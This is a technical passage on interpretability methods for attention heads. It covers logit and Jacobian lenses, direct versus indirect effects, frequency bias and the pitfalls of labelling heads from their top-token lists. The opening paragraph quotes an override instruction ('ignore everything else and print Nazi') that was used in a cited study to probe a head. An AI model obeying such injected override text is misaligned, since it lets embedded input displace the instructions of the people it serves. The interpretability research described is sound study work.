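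Sakarvadia and colleagues gave the model a request to correct the grammar of a sentence about apples. For head 8 in layer 9, their lens returned a newline, an opening bracket, "and", "a", "in" and other common tokens. When they added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list began with "German", "Holocaust", "Naz" and "Reich", so the head's output carries information about the topic. But a lens trained to predict the next word from one head's output will return common words when that output carries little information, and will otherwise use whatever in it correlates with the next word. Sakarvadia and colleagues found their lists richer than those from U, though they left quantitative tests to future work. They also suspect that a different training goal, one that ties a head's output to the model's input, would suit attention heads better.

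The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces this kind of training with a measurement of cause and effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic in July 2026. They ask how the final residual vectors would change if one made a very small change to the stream at an earlier layer. For a single prompt the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. They average this matrix over a thousand prompts, over positions in the text, and over the effects on the same position and all later ones. The scores for a residual vector h are then, again without the normalisation,

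scores = hJ · U

where J is the averaged matrix for h's layer. If J is the identity, this is the logit lens.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers and diverge earlier, where the J-lens still gives readable words. In roughly the first third of the model, even the J-lens gives mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens is quite useful and only somewhat less reliable than the J-lens. They rate the tuned lens below both for inspecting intermediate steps, because it tends to "skip ahead" to the answer.

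They also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and found "Soccer" in the J-lens just before the answer. When they swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby one and left the rest of the stream unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

They found that, at any layer, a small set of J-lens directions can reconstruct a part of the stream that accounts for at most 10% of its variance. For vectors that represent particular concepts, the median is 6–7%. This small part strongly influences what the model reports. When they swapped only this part of one concept's vector for another's, the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, against 5% when they swapped the remainder. The remainder may have other functions, and a list of words gives almost no information about it. These figures are for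 the whole stream, and the share could be higher or lower in a particular head's output.

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and at the remaining layer it was ahead by only a rank of 220 to 221. It also did worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should be its strength. Fitting it to 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference, but the original work used a thousand prompts. The logit lens also does unusually well on GPT-2, and the test did not look for intermediate concepts that the model does not output. The failure is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in small models, but it is much weaker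 evidence about large ones. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face site, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The four lenses differ in what they put between a vector v and its scores:

| Lens | Scores, without normalisation | How the extra part is found |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | vU | There is none |
| Tuned lens | (vA + b)U | Training on the whole stream to match the final prediction |
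| Attention Lens | vL, with a separate L for each head | Training on one head's output to match the final prediction |
| J-lens | vJU | Averaging the effect of small changes on the final stream |

### Direct and indirect effects

The J-lens changes more than the coordinates. It also includes what later layers do with a vector, which the plain projection leaves out. A head's direct effect is what its vector adds to the logits if the outputs of all later components stay the same. Its indirect effect is everything that changes because later components respond to the vector. For a small change along y, with J now the matrix for a single prompt, the two add up:

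yJU = yU + y(J − I)U

I is the identity matrix. The first term on the right is the direct effect, and the second collects all the routes through later heads and feed-forward layers. (The final normalisation, treated as a constant, is again left out.)

A small example with the same five tokens as before shows how different the two lists can be. A head writes y = (0.5, 0, 0), and a later component multiplies the first entry of the stream by 4 and adds the result to the second entry. The head's output therefore causes that component to add an extra (0, 2, 0).

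| Token | Its direction in U | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| cities | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| town | (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tokyo | (0.2, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| comma | (0, 0, 3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A projection of y gives city, cities, town. What the head does to the model's prediction is mainly to raise "Tokyo".

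Something similar may be happening in the head that Yang and colleagues found in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On "The capital city of Japan is", the top token in its list was " cities", which is the wrong next word. If the head acted only directly on the output, it would be pushing the model towards a mistake. More plausibly, later layers use the information that the answer is a city to arrive at "Tokyo". The label "cities" could then be a good description of what the head passes on, even though the direct effect we read it from is not what matters here. Later layers may instead respond to some other part of the vector, and we can't tell from the list which they do.

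Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general objection in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They trained small GPT-2-style models on tasks such as sorting and copying, then rewrote each model as a program similar to those in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each program had a separate variable for every path through the network, and they removed the paths that made little difference to the predictions. For many of the models that handled longer inputs than they had trained on, the remaining program was only a few lines long and gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

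These programs show which route a component's output takes. In one example, a feed-forward layer affects the prediction only through a head in the next layer. The tokens it promotes are found by multiplying its output first by that head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. According to the paper, multiplying by the unembedding matrix straight away means "reading the 'side-effect' in the direct path" and produces an illusory interpretation. The paper adds that many studies still do this and justify it only by the plausibility of the results.

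The objection is mathematically sound for both heads and feed-forward layers. If a component acts mainly through other components, its direct effect is a poor guide to its function, however tidy its list of top tokens. But Huang and colleagues make the point only in a methodological remark, and their models are tiny and trained on one task each. They don't measure how often published readings of heads in large language models are wrong for this reason. In Gao and Gao's experiment on Qwen3-4B, most of the heads' effect passed through later components, which suggests that the problem is not rare there.

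A vector with a strong effect can also have an unreadable list. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to the residual stream. Nadaf computed them by subtracting the average stream on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with 15 worked examples. Across 12 tasks and six models, vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time still projected to incoherent lists of tokens. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers were readable with the logit lens only in layers 28 to 32.

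Drift alone does not seem to explain this. Nadaf collected 14 cases in which steering worked although the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer of the unsteered run, and a simplified tuned lens found it in only one of them. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than its answer. These vectors come from the whole stream, so the result does not show how many individual heads do the same. It does show that an unreadable list is not enough reason to discard a head as unimportant. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that, with the logit lens in general, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never rank high.

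*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the indirect routes through later layers when projecting weights. The method multiplies single columns of weight matrices, including the attention output matrix, by an average Jacobian from that point in the network to the final layer, then applies the unembedding matrix. The paper describes direct projection as the special case that ignores every later layer.

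They then nudged nine models slightly along 720 such directions and compared the actual changes in the logits with the predicted ones. The method correctly predicted whether a token's logit would rise or fall 98% of the time, but it was much less accurate about which tokens would change most. Of the 32 highest and 32 lowest tokens it predicted, 41% were in the actual lists, or 54% for attention output weights. The overlap grew from 21% at the earliest layers they sampled to 67% at the latest. So for an early component, even a calculation that takes the later layers into account may give a mostly wrong list of top tokens, although the directions of change are right. A calculation based on derivatives can be less accurate still for a head's whole output, which is a larger change than these nudges.

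### Heads that steer attention

A head's output can enter the queries or keys of a later head and change where that head attends. This indirect effect does not take the form of words, and its influence on the logits depends on the information at the positions the later head attends to.

One of the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted is a simple example of this. The model copies a string in which no token occurs twice, using the induction mechanism described earlier. One head records the preceding token at each position, and a head in the next layer uses that record to find what to copy. In the program, the first head's record only directs the second head's attention and doesn't contribute directly to the logits. If a researcher projected the first head's output and found the preceding token at the top, the label "repeats the previous word" would fit the projected list but misrepresent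 what the head does, because the model never uses it to repeat the previous word.

Large models have such heads too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about the repeated name, John. This changes the queries of heads in layers 9 and 10, so that those heads attend less to John and more to Mary. Wang and colleagues call the heads in layers 7 and 8 S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the second clause. They help the model predict "Mary" without having to write anything that directly raises the score for "Mary".

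In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". It did so because an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head seems to respond to places that do not belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

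Projecting the earlier head's output at that position might well give Zambian words, and "Zambia" would be a fair label for what the head wrote. But the traced effect was on where another head attended. Predicting a word about Zambia right after "a" would make little sense in most sentences.

Even when a head acts directly, its most distinctive property may be what determines where it attends. Luger and colleagues describe a head that, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which has a similar vowel sound, and copies the line break. Their analysis of its output shows only that a line break goes in and a line break comes out, as it would for a head that copies literally. The head's sensitivity to rhyme is in its query and key weights, which a projection of the output does not include. Another head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by finding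 and copying content that earlier layers have marked as relevant. Its top tokens would therefore depend on the question, and someone who saw the lists from ten questions would have no reason to suspect that the head selects answers.

### Heads that suppress tokens

The last assumption is that reading the top of the ranking is enough. In the same study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two groups of heads with opposite effects. Name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it, so their projection has "Mary" at or near the top. Negative name movers, in layers 10 and 11, also attend to "Mary" but write a vector that lowers its logit, so their projection has "Mary" at the bottom of a list of about 50,000 tokens.

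In the small example, let a suppressing head write y = (−2, −0.5, 0). The scores are 0 for the comma, −0.9 for Tokyo, −1.65 for town, −1.95 for cities and −2 for city. The head's one clear effect is to make words for settlements less likely, but the comma ranks first, only because the head doesn't affect it. In a real vocabulary, the top tokens are whichever ones happen to point away from the suppressed ones, and they are often unrelated to each other. A person or model that sees only these top tokens will either find no pattern or invent one.

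The remedy is to read both ends of the ranking, as Elhelo and Geva do. This needs no extra computation, because the same multiplication gives all the scores. For single columns of weights, as for singular vectors, neither end has priority. Cui and colleagues point out that the number multiplying a column can be negative, which reverses the whole ranking.

Reading both ends does not always help. Cui and colleagues print the tokens at both ends of six directions in Mistral-7B. One direction in the query weights has "field" in several spellings at one end and "complete" at the other. A direction in a feed-forward layer has "terrain", "slope" and "landscape" opposite "grade". The only example from attention output weights has "uses" and "hist" at one end and an arrow and "swer" at the other, and these tokens form no clear theme.

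A label based on tokens at the bottom of a list also needs careful wording. "Mary" at the bottom means the head lowers "Mary" on this prompt, where it attends to that name. A label such as "names" would fit both a name mover and a negative name mover and hide the most important difference between them.

### Where a plain projection is reliable

The projection is still correct for the direct path, because a logit splits exactly into direct contributions when the final divisor is held fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common name for this calculation, direct logit attribution, but its formula normalises each component's vector separately. This makes large and small vectors about the same length, so their contributions no longer add up to the logit. The order of the tokens for one head changes little, but the sizes of the contributions can be misleading.

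Some heads affect the output mostly through the direct path. In the last layer of a standard model, only one feed-forward network comes after the heads, and there are no later heads whose attention they could change. The J-lens and the logit lens agree towards the end of the network, as we would expect if drift and indirect effects matter little there. Name movers also act mostly through the direct path, since they copy a name into the output, and their lists show this.

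Many heads in the middle and later layers also have lists that are unlikely to be accidents. In the one headed by " cities", five words for settlements, in two languages, rank at the top out of 128,000 tokens. This shows that the head's vector points towards those words in the model's output coordinates, which needs an explanation even if the head acts indirectly. The most likely explanation is that the head handles information about settlements.

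This is why projection remains a good way to find candidates, and why its failures vary by layer. A readable list from layer 30 is fairly strong evidence about which words the head promotes, but an unreadable list from layer 3 is very weak evidence that a head does nothing of interest. Readable lists from the middle of the network are hard to interpret because the content of the list may be right while the effect inferred from it is wrong.

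For a single head on a single prompt, a researcher can check how much later layers change the head's effect by comparing yU with yJU. Standard software can compute yJU without building J by following a small change along y through the rest of the network, which takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. If yU and yJU have the same top and bottom tokens, later layers don't much change which tokens the head promotes or suppresses, at least for small changes and at that position. If " cities" is the top token in yU but "Tokyo" is the top token in yJU, the head works mainly through later layers, and a label based on yU describes only what the head passes to them.

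## The top-k token list

Every lens described so far gives one score per vocabulary token, or about 128,000 scores for one Llama 3 head on one prompt. Researchers sort the scores, keep the k highest, and usually print the tokens without their scores. A labelling model then receives perhaps five or ten tokens. The label can depend largely on choices made before labelling, such as how many tokens to keep and which prompts to run.

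### What the list leaves out

A list of tokens without their scores does not show how far apart the scores are. Suppose one head scores "cities" at 8.0, "towns" at 2.1 and "villages" at 2.0, while another scores them at 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0. The two lists are identical, but the first head scores one word far above the rest, while the second barely separates its top tokens from the hundreds that probably follow. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual procedure as turning the scores into probabilities with a softmax and inspecting the most probable tokens. The list shows the gaps only if the researcher prints these probabilities too.

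Tokens below rank k can matter when a head raises a large class of words by similar amounts. Elhelo and Geva report that capitalised tokens with a leading space make up a quarter of GPT-2 XL's vocabulary, which is more than 12,000 tokens. If a head raised all of them about equally, small accidental differences would decide which ten ranked highest. If those ten were surnames, the label "surnames" would be far too narrow.

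The list also omits the bottom of the ranking, where a suppressing head has its clearest effect. In the six models that Elhelo and Geva studied, 20% to 36% of the heads that implement any of the relations they tested implement at least one in its suppressive form. Their labelling pipeline collects only the top targets, so it never gives the labelling model the words that a head suppresses. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), which studies feed-forward layers, keeps the sixteen highest and the sixteen lowest tokens for each direction, a format that would also suit attention heads.

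Finally, the list doesn't show how large the head's output is. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies all its scores by that number, which doesn't change their order. Yang and colleagues found heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose top tokens are spellings of "Python", and inserted scaled-up copies of those heads' average outputs while the model was completing JavaScript code. The inserted vectors had the same top-k list at every scale, but the model kept writing JavaScript with a small scaling factor, switched to Python 90% of the time with a moderate one, and just repeated "Python" with a large one.

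The size of a head's output also varies without any intervention. Yang and colleagues found that lexical task heads, the heads whose lists describe the task, write longer vectors on average when the model answers correctly. When they added worked examples to the prompt, accuracy rose with the number or output strength of these heads in 14 of 17 tasks. Printing the scores and the length of the head's output vector next to the tokens is easy and would let a reader distinguish a strong head from a weak one with the same list.

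### How many tokens to keep

The list may contain only one word in several spellings if k is small, and many tokens that have little to do with what the head does if k is large. The right k depends on the vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary usually has more tokens for the same word. For "water", Elhelo and Geva list 13 tokens in Llama 3.1, including German, French and Spanish words, but only five each in Pythia and GPT-2. For "love", they list 11 in Llama 3.1, five in Pythia and three in GPT-2.

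This is why they use k = 25 for Llama 3.1 and k = 10 for the smaller vocabularies, or about one token in 5,000. For relations that copy a word, they used 1 and 3 instead to make the test stricter. These values suit a test of whether a known word appears near the top. Labelling has a different purpose, and for it Elhelo and Geva keep only five targets per source token and rely on 30 source tokens to make the pattern clear.

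Increasing k never lowers the number of heads counted as a given kind, because the top 20 tokens include the top 10. Yang and colleagues count a head as a lexical task head on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a preset list for the task, and they confirm that this number grows with k. So we can't compare the number of "city heads" in two studies that used different values of k.

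#### Spellings, fragments and translations

Even with a sensible k, a list often contains fewer distinct words than tokens. On the prompt "The antonym of push is", Yang and colleagues found two heads whose top five tokens were all versions of "ant", with and without capitals or a leading space. A labelling model that saw only the tokens might reasonably answer "insects". Someone who also saw the prompt would guess that "ant" is the start of "antonym". On "The plural of mouse is", another head's top five tokens were all versions of "pl", which is probably the start of "plural".

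The prompt does not always show which word a fragment comes from. Yang and colleagues also tested antonyms, with worked examples that included "revoke: grant". One head's list consisted of versions of "rev". This could be the start of "reverse", which describes the task, or of "revoke", which merely occurs in the prompt. Elhelo and Geva report that several tokens in their lists came out as unreadable characters.

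A simple remedy is to ignore spaces and capitals, merge tokens that are then identical, and fill the list with k distinct words. This would improve many lists but ruin some. Elhelo and Geva found heads that turn "water" into "Water", and merging these tokens would hide the heads' whole function. It is safer to merge tokens for display and keep the original list for checking.

Translations also take up places in the list, but they are much stronger evidence about meaning than repeated spellings, such as five versions of "ant". One head's list for antonyms includes "opposite", "reverse" and a Vietnamese word for "reverse". These words are spelled differently, so a head that merely favours certain strings of letters would be unlikely to promote all three.

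### Common tokens and long vectors

Some tokens appear in many lists for reasons that have little to do with the particular head. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction d in the residual stream's space approximately encodes how common each token is. If p(t) is the share of token t in a large body of text, then

score of t in dU ≈ log p(t) + a constant

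Least squares gives d from the unembedding matrix and token counts, without running the model. The relation holds in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, though the fit usually covers only the most common 70% of the vocabulary. The relation is absent before training and appears within a few thousand training steps.

Liu and colleagues then split the model's final vector into a multiple of d and a remainder at right angles to it. Because the split is linear, it works for one head's output as well:

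y = λd + r, so yU = λ(dU) + rU

Suppose commas make up 4% of all tokens and "cities" 0.01%. The comma is 400 times as common, and the natural logarithm of 400 is about 6. If λ is 0.1 for a head, the first term adds about 0.6 more to the comma's score than to the score of "cities". The comma would still rank higher if the remainder added 0.5 more to "cities" than to the comma.

If λ is negative, the same term lowers the scores of common tokens and fills the top of the list with rare ones. Liu and colleagues saw a negative λ in the final vector of Llama-3.1-70B once the model had processed enough coherent text. They did not publish values for individual heads, but they note that any component, including a head, changes the model's reliance on word frequency to the extent that it writes along d.

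*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports a related pattern in the residual stream as a whole. In early layers, the top token is usually one of the ten most frequent tokens in the training text, and deeper layers increasingly replace it with rarer words that suit the context. The paper used the tuned lens, which may produce part of this pattern because trained lenses tend to default to common words.

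The failed attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 shows how badly common tokens can mislead. Much of the logit lens's apparent accuracy at the earliest layer came from GPT-2's final bias, which favours common tokens. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, the amount the bias adds to a token's score had a correlation of 0.656 with log token frequency. When the bias was removed, the lens's median rank for the model's actual next token fell from 43rd to 910th across the test prompts.

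In a second test, the J-lens seemed to do better. With only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix, it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever ranked first, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. An easy check for heads would be to see which tokens recur across the lists of many unrelated heads, since a token that tops many lists is poor evidence about any one head.

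One can also remove the effect of frequency by subtracting λd from y before projecting. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* does something similar for feed-forward layers. It removes the one, four or eight strongest directions of the unembedding matrix, compares the results with the raw projection, and reports how common the listed tokens are.

However, Liu and colleagues argue that the frequency direction is a useful part of the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved more school maths problems when they reduced λ and performed worse when they increased it. If a head's main role is to adjust λ, subtracting λd removes the evidence of that role from the list. A researcher would do better to look at the lists with and without the subtraction, since a large difference between them is informative.

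The length of token vectors creates a separate bias, as with the long comma vector in the earlier example. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that less probable and less interpretable tokens tend to have longer vectors in GPT-2 small. The length bias can therefore bring obscure tokens to the top of the list even when the frequency bias favours commas, and the two biases may not cancel for a particular head.

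To avoid the length bias, the paper subtracts the average token vector ē from each token's vector e, scales the result to length 1, and measures how much of it lies in the space that the head can write to:

score = ‖ P (e − ē) / ‖e − ē‖ ‖

Here P is the projection onto that space, which has 64 dimensions out of 768 in GPT-2 small. A score of 1 means the head can write exactly in the token's direction. A token with a random direction would score about √(64/768), or 0.29, which gives a baseline. The paper prints the ten highest-scoring tokens for each head. Because the score has no sign and does not depend on a prompt, the list shows which tokens the head could promote or suppress, but not which ones it does promote.

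### Two lists from the same weights

Two sensible ways of choosing a head's strongest mappings can select very different sets. In GPT-2 XL, Elhelo and Geva compared the largest entries of M with the mappings they chose by ratio and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01. Jaccard similarity is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of 150 pairs with this similarity would share about three.

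The figure exaggerates the difference in meaning. The items are pairs of tokens, so (France, Paris) and (French, Paris) count as different even though they have the same target and nearly the same source. The Jaccard similarity also treats "cities" and "Cities" as unrelated. Two sets with no pairs in common could therefore deserve the same label. But they may not, so a researcher who reports a label from one selection should at least check whether the other leads to the same label.

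### One head, many prompts

When the list comes from a head's actual output, it also depends on the prompt. Yang and colleagues print several lists for head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the head from the "cities" example:

| Prompt | Top tokens for layer 16, head 25 |
|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | " cities", " Cities", "城市" (city), " towns", "cities" |
| The company that produces Mini E is | " companies", "companies", "Companies", " firms" |
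| The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is | "countries", "Countries", "国家" (country), "nations" |
| The instrument Tom Fletcher plays is the | "azzi", " Seeder", "陵" (tomb), " instruments", " pillar" |

Each of the first three lists has an obvious label, but none of these labels describes the head in general. Together, the lists suggest that the head writes the plural name of the kind of thing the prompt asks for, which a labelling model would not have inferred from any single list. This description would also explain " instruments" in the last list, where the other tokens look like noise.

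Two different heads can even have more similar lists than one head has on two prompts. When the prompt gave examples of countries and their capitals, this head and head 4 in layer 17 shared four of the six distinct tokens in their top-five lists, a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. This head's own lists for the capital and company prompts shared no tokens. Yang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their lexical task heads, so a typical head's lists may vary less or be less readable.

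Some of the variation comes from attention. Elhelo and Geva's weights-based score for copying names is 0.88 for head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, so the head should copy 88% of the names in their test set. The measured score was only 0.23 on prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on prompts with examples of a name followed by an arrow and the same name. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the head pays less attention to the name in some contexts. A researcher who tried only the first kind of prompt could easily miss that the head copies names.

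#### Combining prompts

The obvious response is to use many prompts, but there are several ways to combine the results. One is to average the head's output vectors and project the average. Another is to make a list for each prompt and count how often each token appears. Suppose a head gives these scores on two prompts:

| Token | Capital prompt | Company prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 4 | 0 | 2 |
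| companies | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| names | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average puts "names" first, although it was first on neither prompt. If we keep only the top token from each prompt, "names" disappears, and "cities" and "companies" tie. Here "names" might be a fair summary of what the head does. But a comma with a moderate score on every prompt would also rank first, so averaging can strengthen the bias towards common tokens. Averaging also gives more weight to prompts on which the head writes a longer vector, whereas counting top tokens weights all prompts equally.

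Averaging works better across prompts that share a task. Yang and colleagues average head outputs within a task before inserting them into other prompts, to keep information about the task rather than a particular answer such as "Tokyo". They assign heads to tasks by counting lists instead, and a head qualifies if its list passes their test on at least 10% of the prompts. This includes heads that are active only sometimes, but a head can qualify as a "city head" even if 90% of its lists contain no word for a city.

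Pooling across tasks makes sense only if one description can fit the whole head. Elhelo and Geva sorted their 20 relations into four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Among heads that implement at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama 3.1 models. They looked for only 20 relations and probably missed other roles, so the true shares may be higher. For heads with relations from several categories, it makes more sense to group prompts by task or by the similarity of their lists, and to label each group separately.

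A head's weights give a rough measure of how much its lists can vary. Elhelo and Geva scaled the token vectors to the same length, found the target that the head promotes most for each token in the vocabulary, and counted the different targets. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, this number generally fell with depth but rose slightly in the last layers. One pooled list may therefore represent a late head better than an early one, though the measure leaves out attention and the effect of context.

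### Measuring coherence without a labelling model

Before asking a model to name what a list has in common, we can calculate whether its tokens resemble each other. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes the Vocabulary Cluster Score, or VCS. It is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in the list:

VCS = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ cos(wₐ, w_b), summed over all pairs a < b

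where wₐ and w_b are the tokens' unembedding vectors. Miyashita uses k = 20, which gives 190 pairs. With the five-token vocabulary from the earlier examples, the list city, cities, town has cosines of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.95, so its VCS is 0.95. In the list comma, city, cities, the comma is at right angles to the other two tokens, and the score falls to 0.32.

Miyashita calculated VCS for lists from the singular vectors of the unembedding matrix itself, but the formula applies equally well to a list from a head. The results show how coherence and meaning can come apart:

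| Model | What the top tokens have in common | VCS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Old English spellings with the long s (ſ) | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean characters | 0.62–0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably" | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Numbers | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Nouns such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" | 0.10 |

Words such as "itſelf" and "Houſe" score highest. They share the long s (ſ), a form of the letter that went out of use around 1800. The Korean tokens share a script but little meaning. The adverbs all express a writer's attitude to a statement, and most people would find them easy to label, yet they score far lower.

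Two tokens have similar unembedding vectors if the model tends to raise or lower their scores together. This is often true of words with related meanings, and also of words in the same script. To predict the text of an eighteenth-century book, for example, the model has to raise the scores of hundreds of long-s spellings at once, whatever they mean. Miyashita acknowledges that a high score can reflect meaning, script or grammatical function, and that someone has to read the tokens to find out which.

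Other properties of the list can raise the score. Five spellings of "ant" probably have similar vectors, so a list made up of spellings of one word may look very coherent. Merging spellings before computing the score helps with this. Tokens of similar frequency also have similar components along the direction that Liu and colleagues found. Comparing the list with random tokens of the same frequency helps account for that similarity.

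Selecting the top-k tokens also creates some coherence. All the tokens on a list score highly against the same vector y, so their vectors tend to point partly towards it. If each has a cosine of 0.3 with y, that shared component alone gives every pair a cosine of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, even if the tokens are otherwise unrelated. A VCS of 0.1 may therefore come mostly from the selection. It is fairer to compare a head's list with the top-k lists of random vectors in the same model, which are selected in the same way. If the head's list scores no higher, its tokens may still share a meaning, as Miyashita's nouns do, but the score is not evidence of it.

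## Turning a token list into a label

A coherence score shows at most that the tokens on a list resemble each other. Someone still has to decide what they have in common, and it is easy to decide too quickly. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical case, in which researchers interpret a vector as encoding the concept of food because its top tokens include "Food" and "food". But these are two spellings of one word, so they are equally consistent with a vector that promotes only that word. Tokens such as "bread" or "restaurant" near the top would be better evidence for the concept.

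### Four claims behind one label

A researcher who calls head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a "city head" could mean any of four things:

| Claim | For this head | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens share a theme | The top five tokens on the Japan prompt are words for settlements | The list |
| The head promotes the theme on these inputs | On that prompt, the head raises words for settlements, including ones not on the list | Scores of other settlement words and of unrelated words |
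| The head does so generally | The head raises words for settlements on most texts | Lists from many other inputs |
| The model's behaviour depends on it | The model names capitals less reliably without the head | Interventions on the head |

The five tokens on the list share a theme, but they can't establish that the head promotes settlement words as a class. A researcher can check this by comparing the scores of settlement words that are not on the list, such as "villages" and "suburbs", with those of random words of similar frequency. If the list was computed from the head's weights rather than from real inputs, the claim is about what the head would write if it attended only to certain tokens.

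On a question about who makes a car, this head's list fills with words for companies, so the head does not promote settlement words in general. The list also does not show whether the model depends on the head. Later layers may not use what a head promotes, and vectors with incoherent lists, such as Nadaf's function vectors, can have strong effects.

The label "city head" can stand for all four claims, so a researcher can switch between them without noticing. A longer label, such as "Top tokens on capital-city prompts: words for settlements", helps because it commits the researcher to much less.

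### Matching preset words

The simplest way to assign a label is to decide in advance which words would justify it. Yang and colleagues do this for lexical task heads, using a list of descriptive terms they wrote for each of 17 tasks. The list for naming a product's maker has 22 entries, including "producer" and several forms of "company", "firm" and "corporation". Their prompts come in two styles, those that state the task and those that only give examples of it. A head matches on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list, and it qualifies for the task if it matches on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style.

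Matching takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and fixes the label before anyone sees the list. Chance matches are also rare. If a head's top ten tokens were drawn at random from 128,000, the chance of hitting one of 22 given tokens would be about 10 × 22 / 128,000, or 0.17%. About two of the model's 1,024 heads would then match on any one prompt, but hardly any would match on 10% of a large set of prompts.

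However, real lists are not random draws, and a list can contain a match without having a theme. On the prompt "What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's", the top five tokens of head 13 in layer 14 were " Quiz", " company", "itors", " ce" and " URI". Yang and colleagues include this list among their examples of lexical task heads. It passes the rule because " company" is in second place, but the other four tokens have nothing to do with companies or with each other. Someone who saw only these five tokens should answer that there is no pattern. The prompt contains the word "company", so the head may have copied it.

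The rule and an ordinary reading also differ on other lists in the same tables. The last column shows what most people would probably call each list.

| Head | Task | Top five tokens | Preset terms among them | Ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 24 | Product's maker | " company", " compan", " firm", " Company", "公司" (company) | " company", " firm", " Company" | Companies |
| Layer 22, head 29 | Product's maker | " game", "game", " company", " Game", "Game" | " company" | Games |
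| Layer 14, head 13 | Product's maker | " Quiz", " company", "itors", " ce", " URI" | " company" | No pattern |
| Layer 29, head 31 | Country's capital | " travel", " tour", " tourist", " tours", " tourism" | None | Tourism |

The "games" list comes from the Game Boy prompt too, so its main theme may also be copied. Yang and colleagues' terms for naming an athlete's sport include "game", so this list would also match that task if checked against them. The "tourism" list has no preset term in its top five, so its head must be among the examples because of a token further down or its lists on other prompts.

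Prompts that only give examples help rule out copying. "Acura TL: Honda; Lancia 037: Fiat" defines the same task without containing the word "company". On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both styles of prompt. Copying the task's name from the prompt therefore can't explain most of these heads, though it may explain some.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of terms is subjective. Their terms for musical instruments, for example, include "device" and "apparatus". To check how much the choice matters, they had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta write new lists of terms, and these picked out comparable heads. This suggests that the exact terms matter little, but it doesn't justify the one-match rule, because any sensible list of company words would match "Quiz, company, itors". Requiring two or three matches would exclude such cases,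 but it would also favour words that have many spellings in the vocabulary, unless the researcher merged the spellings first.

Matching's main drawback is that it finds only what the researcher thought to look for. It suits a question such as which heads write the name of the task, but it can't reveal what an unfamiliar head does.

### Choosing from fixed categories

A labelling model can also choose each label from a fixed set of categories. Researchers can then count the heads in each category by layer or compare two models, which is difficult with free text.

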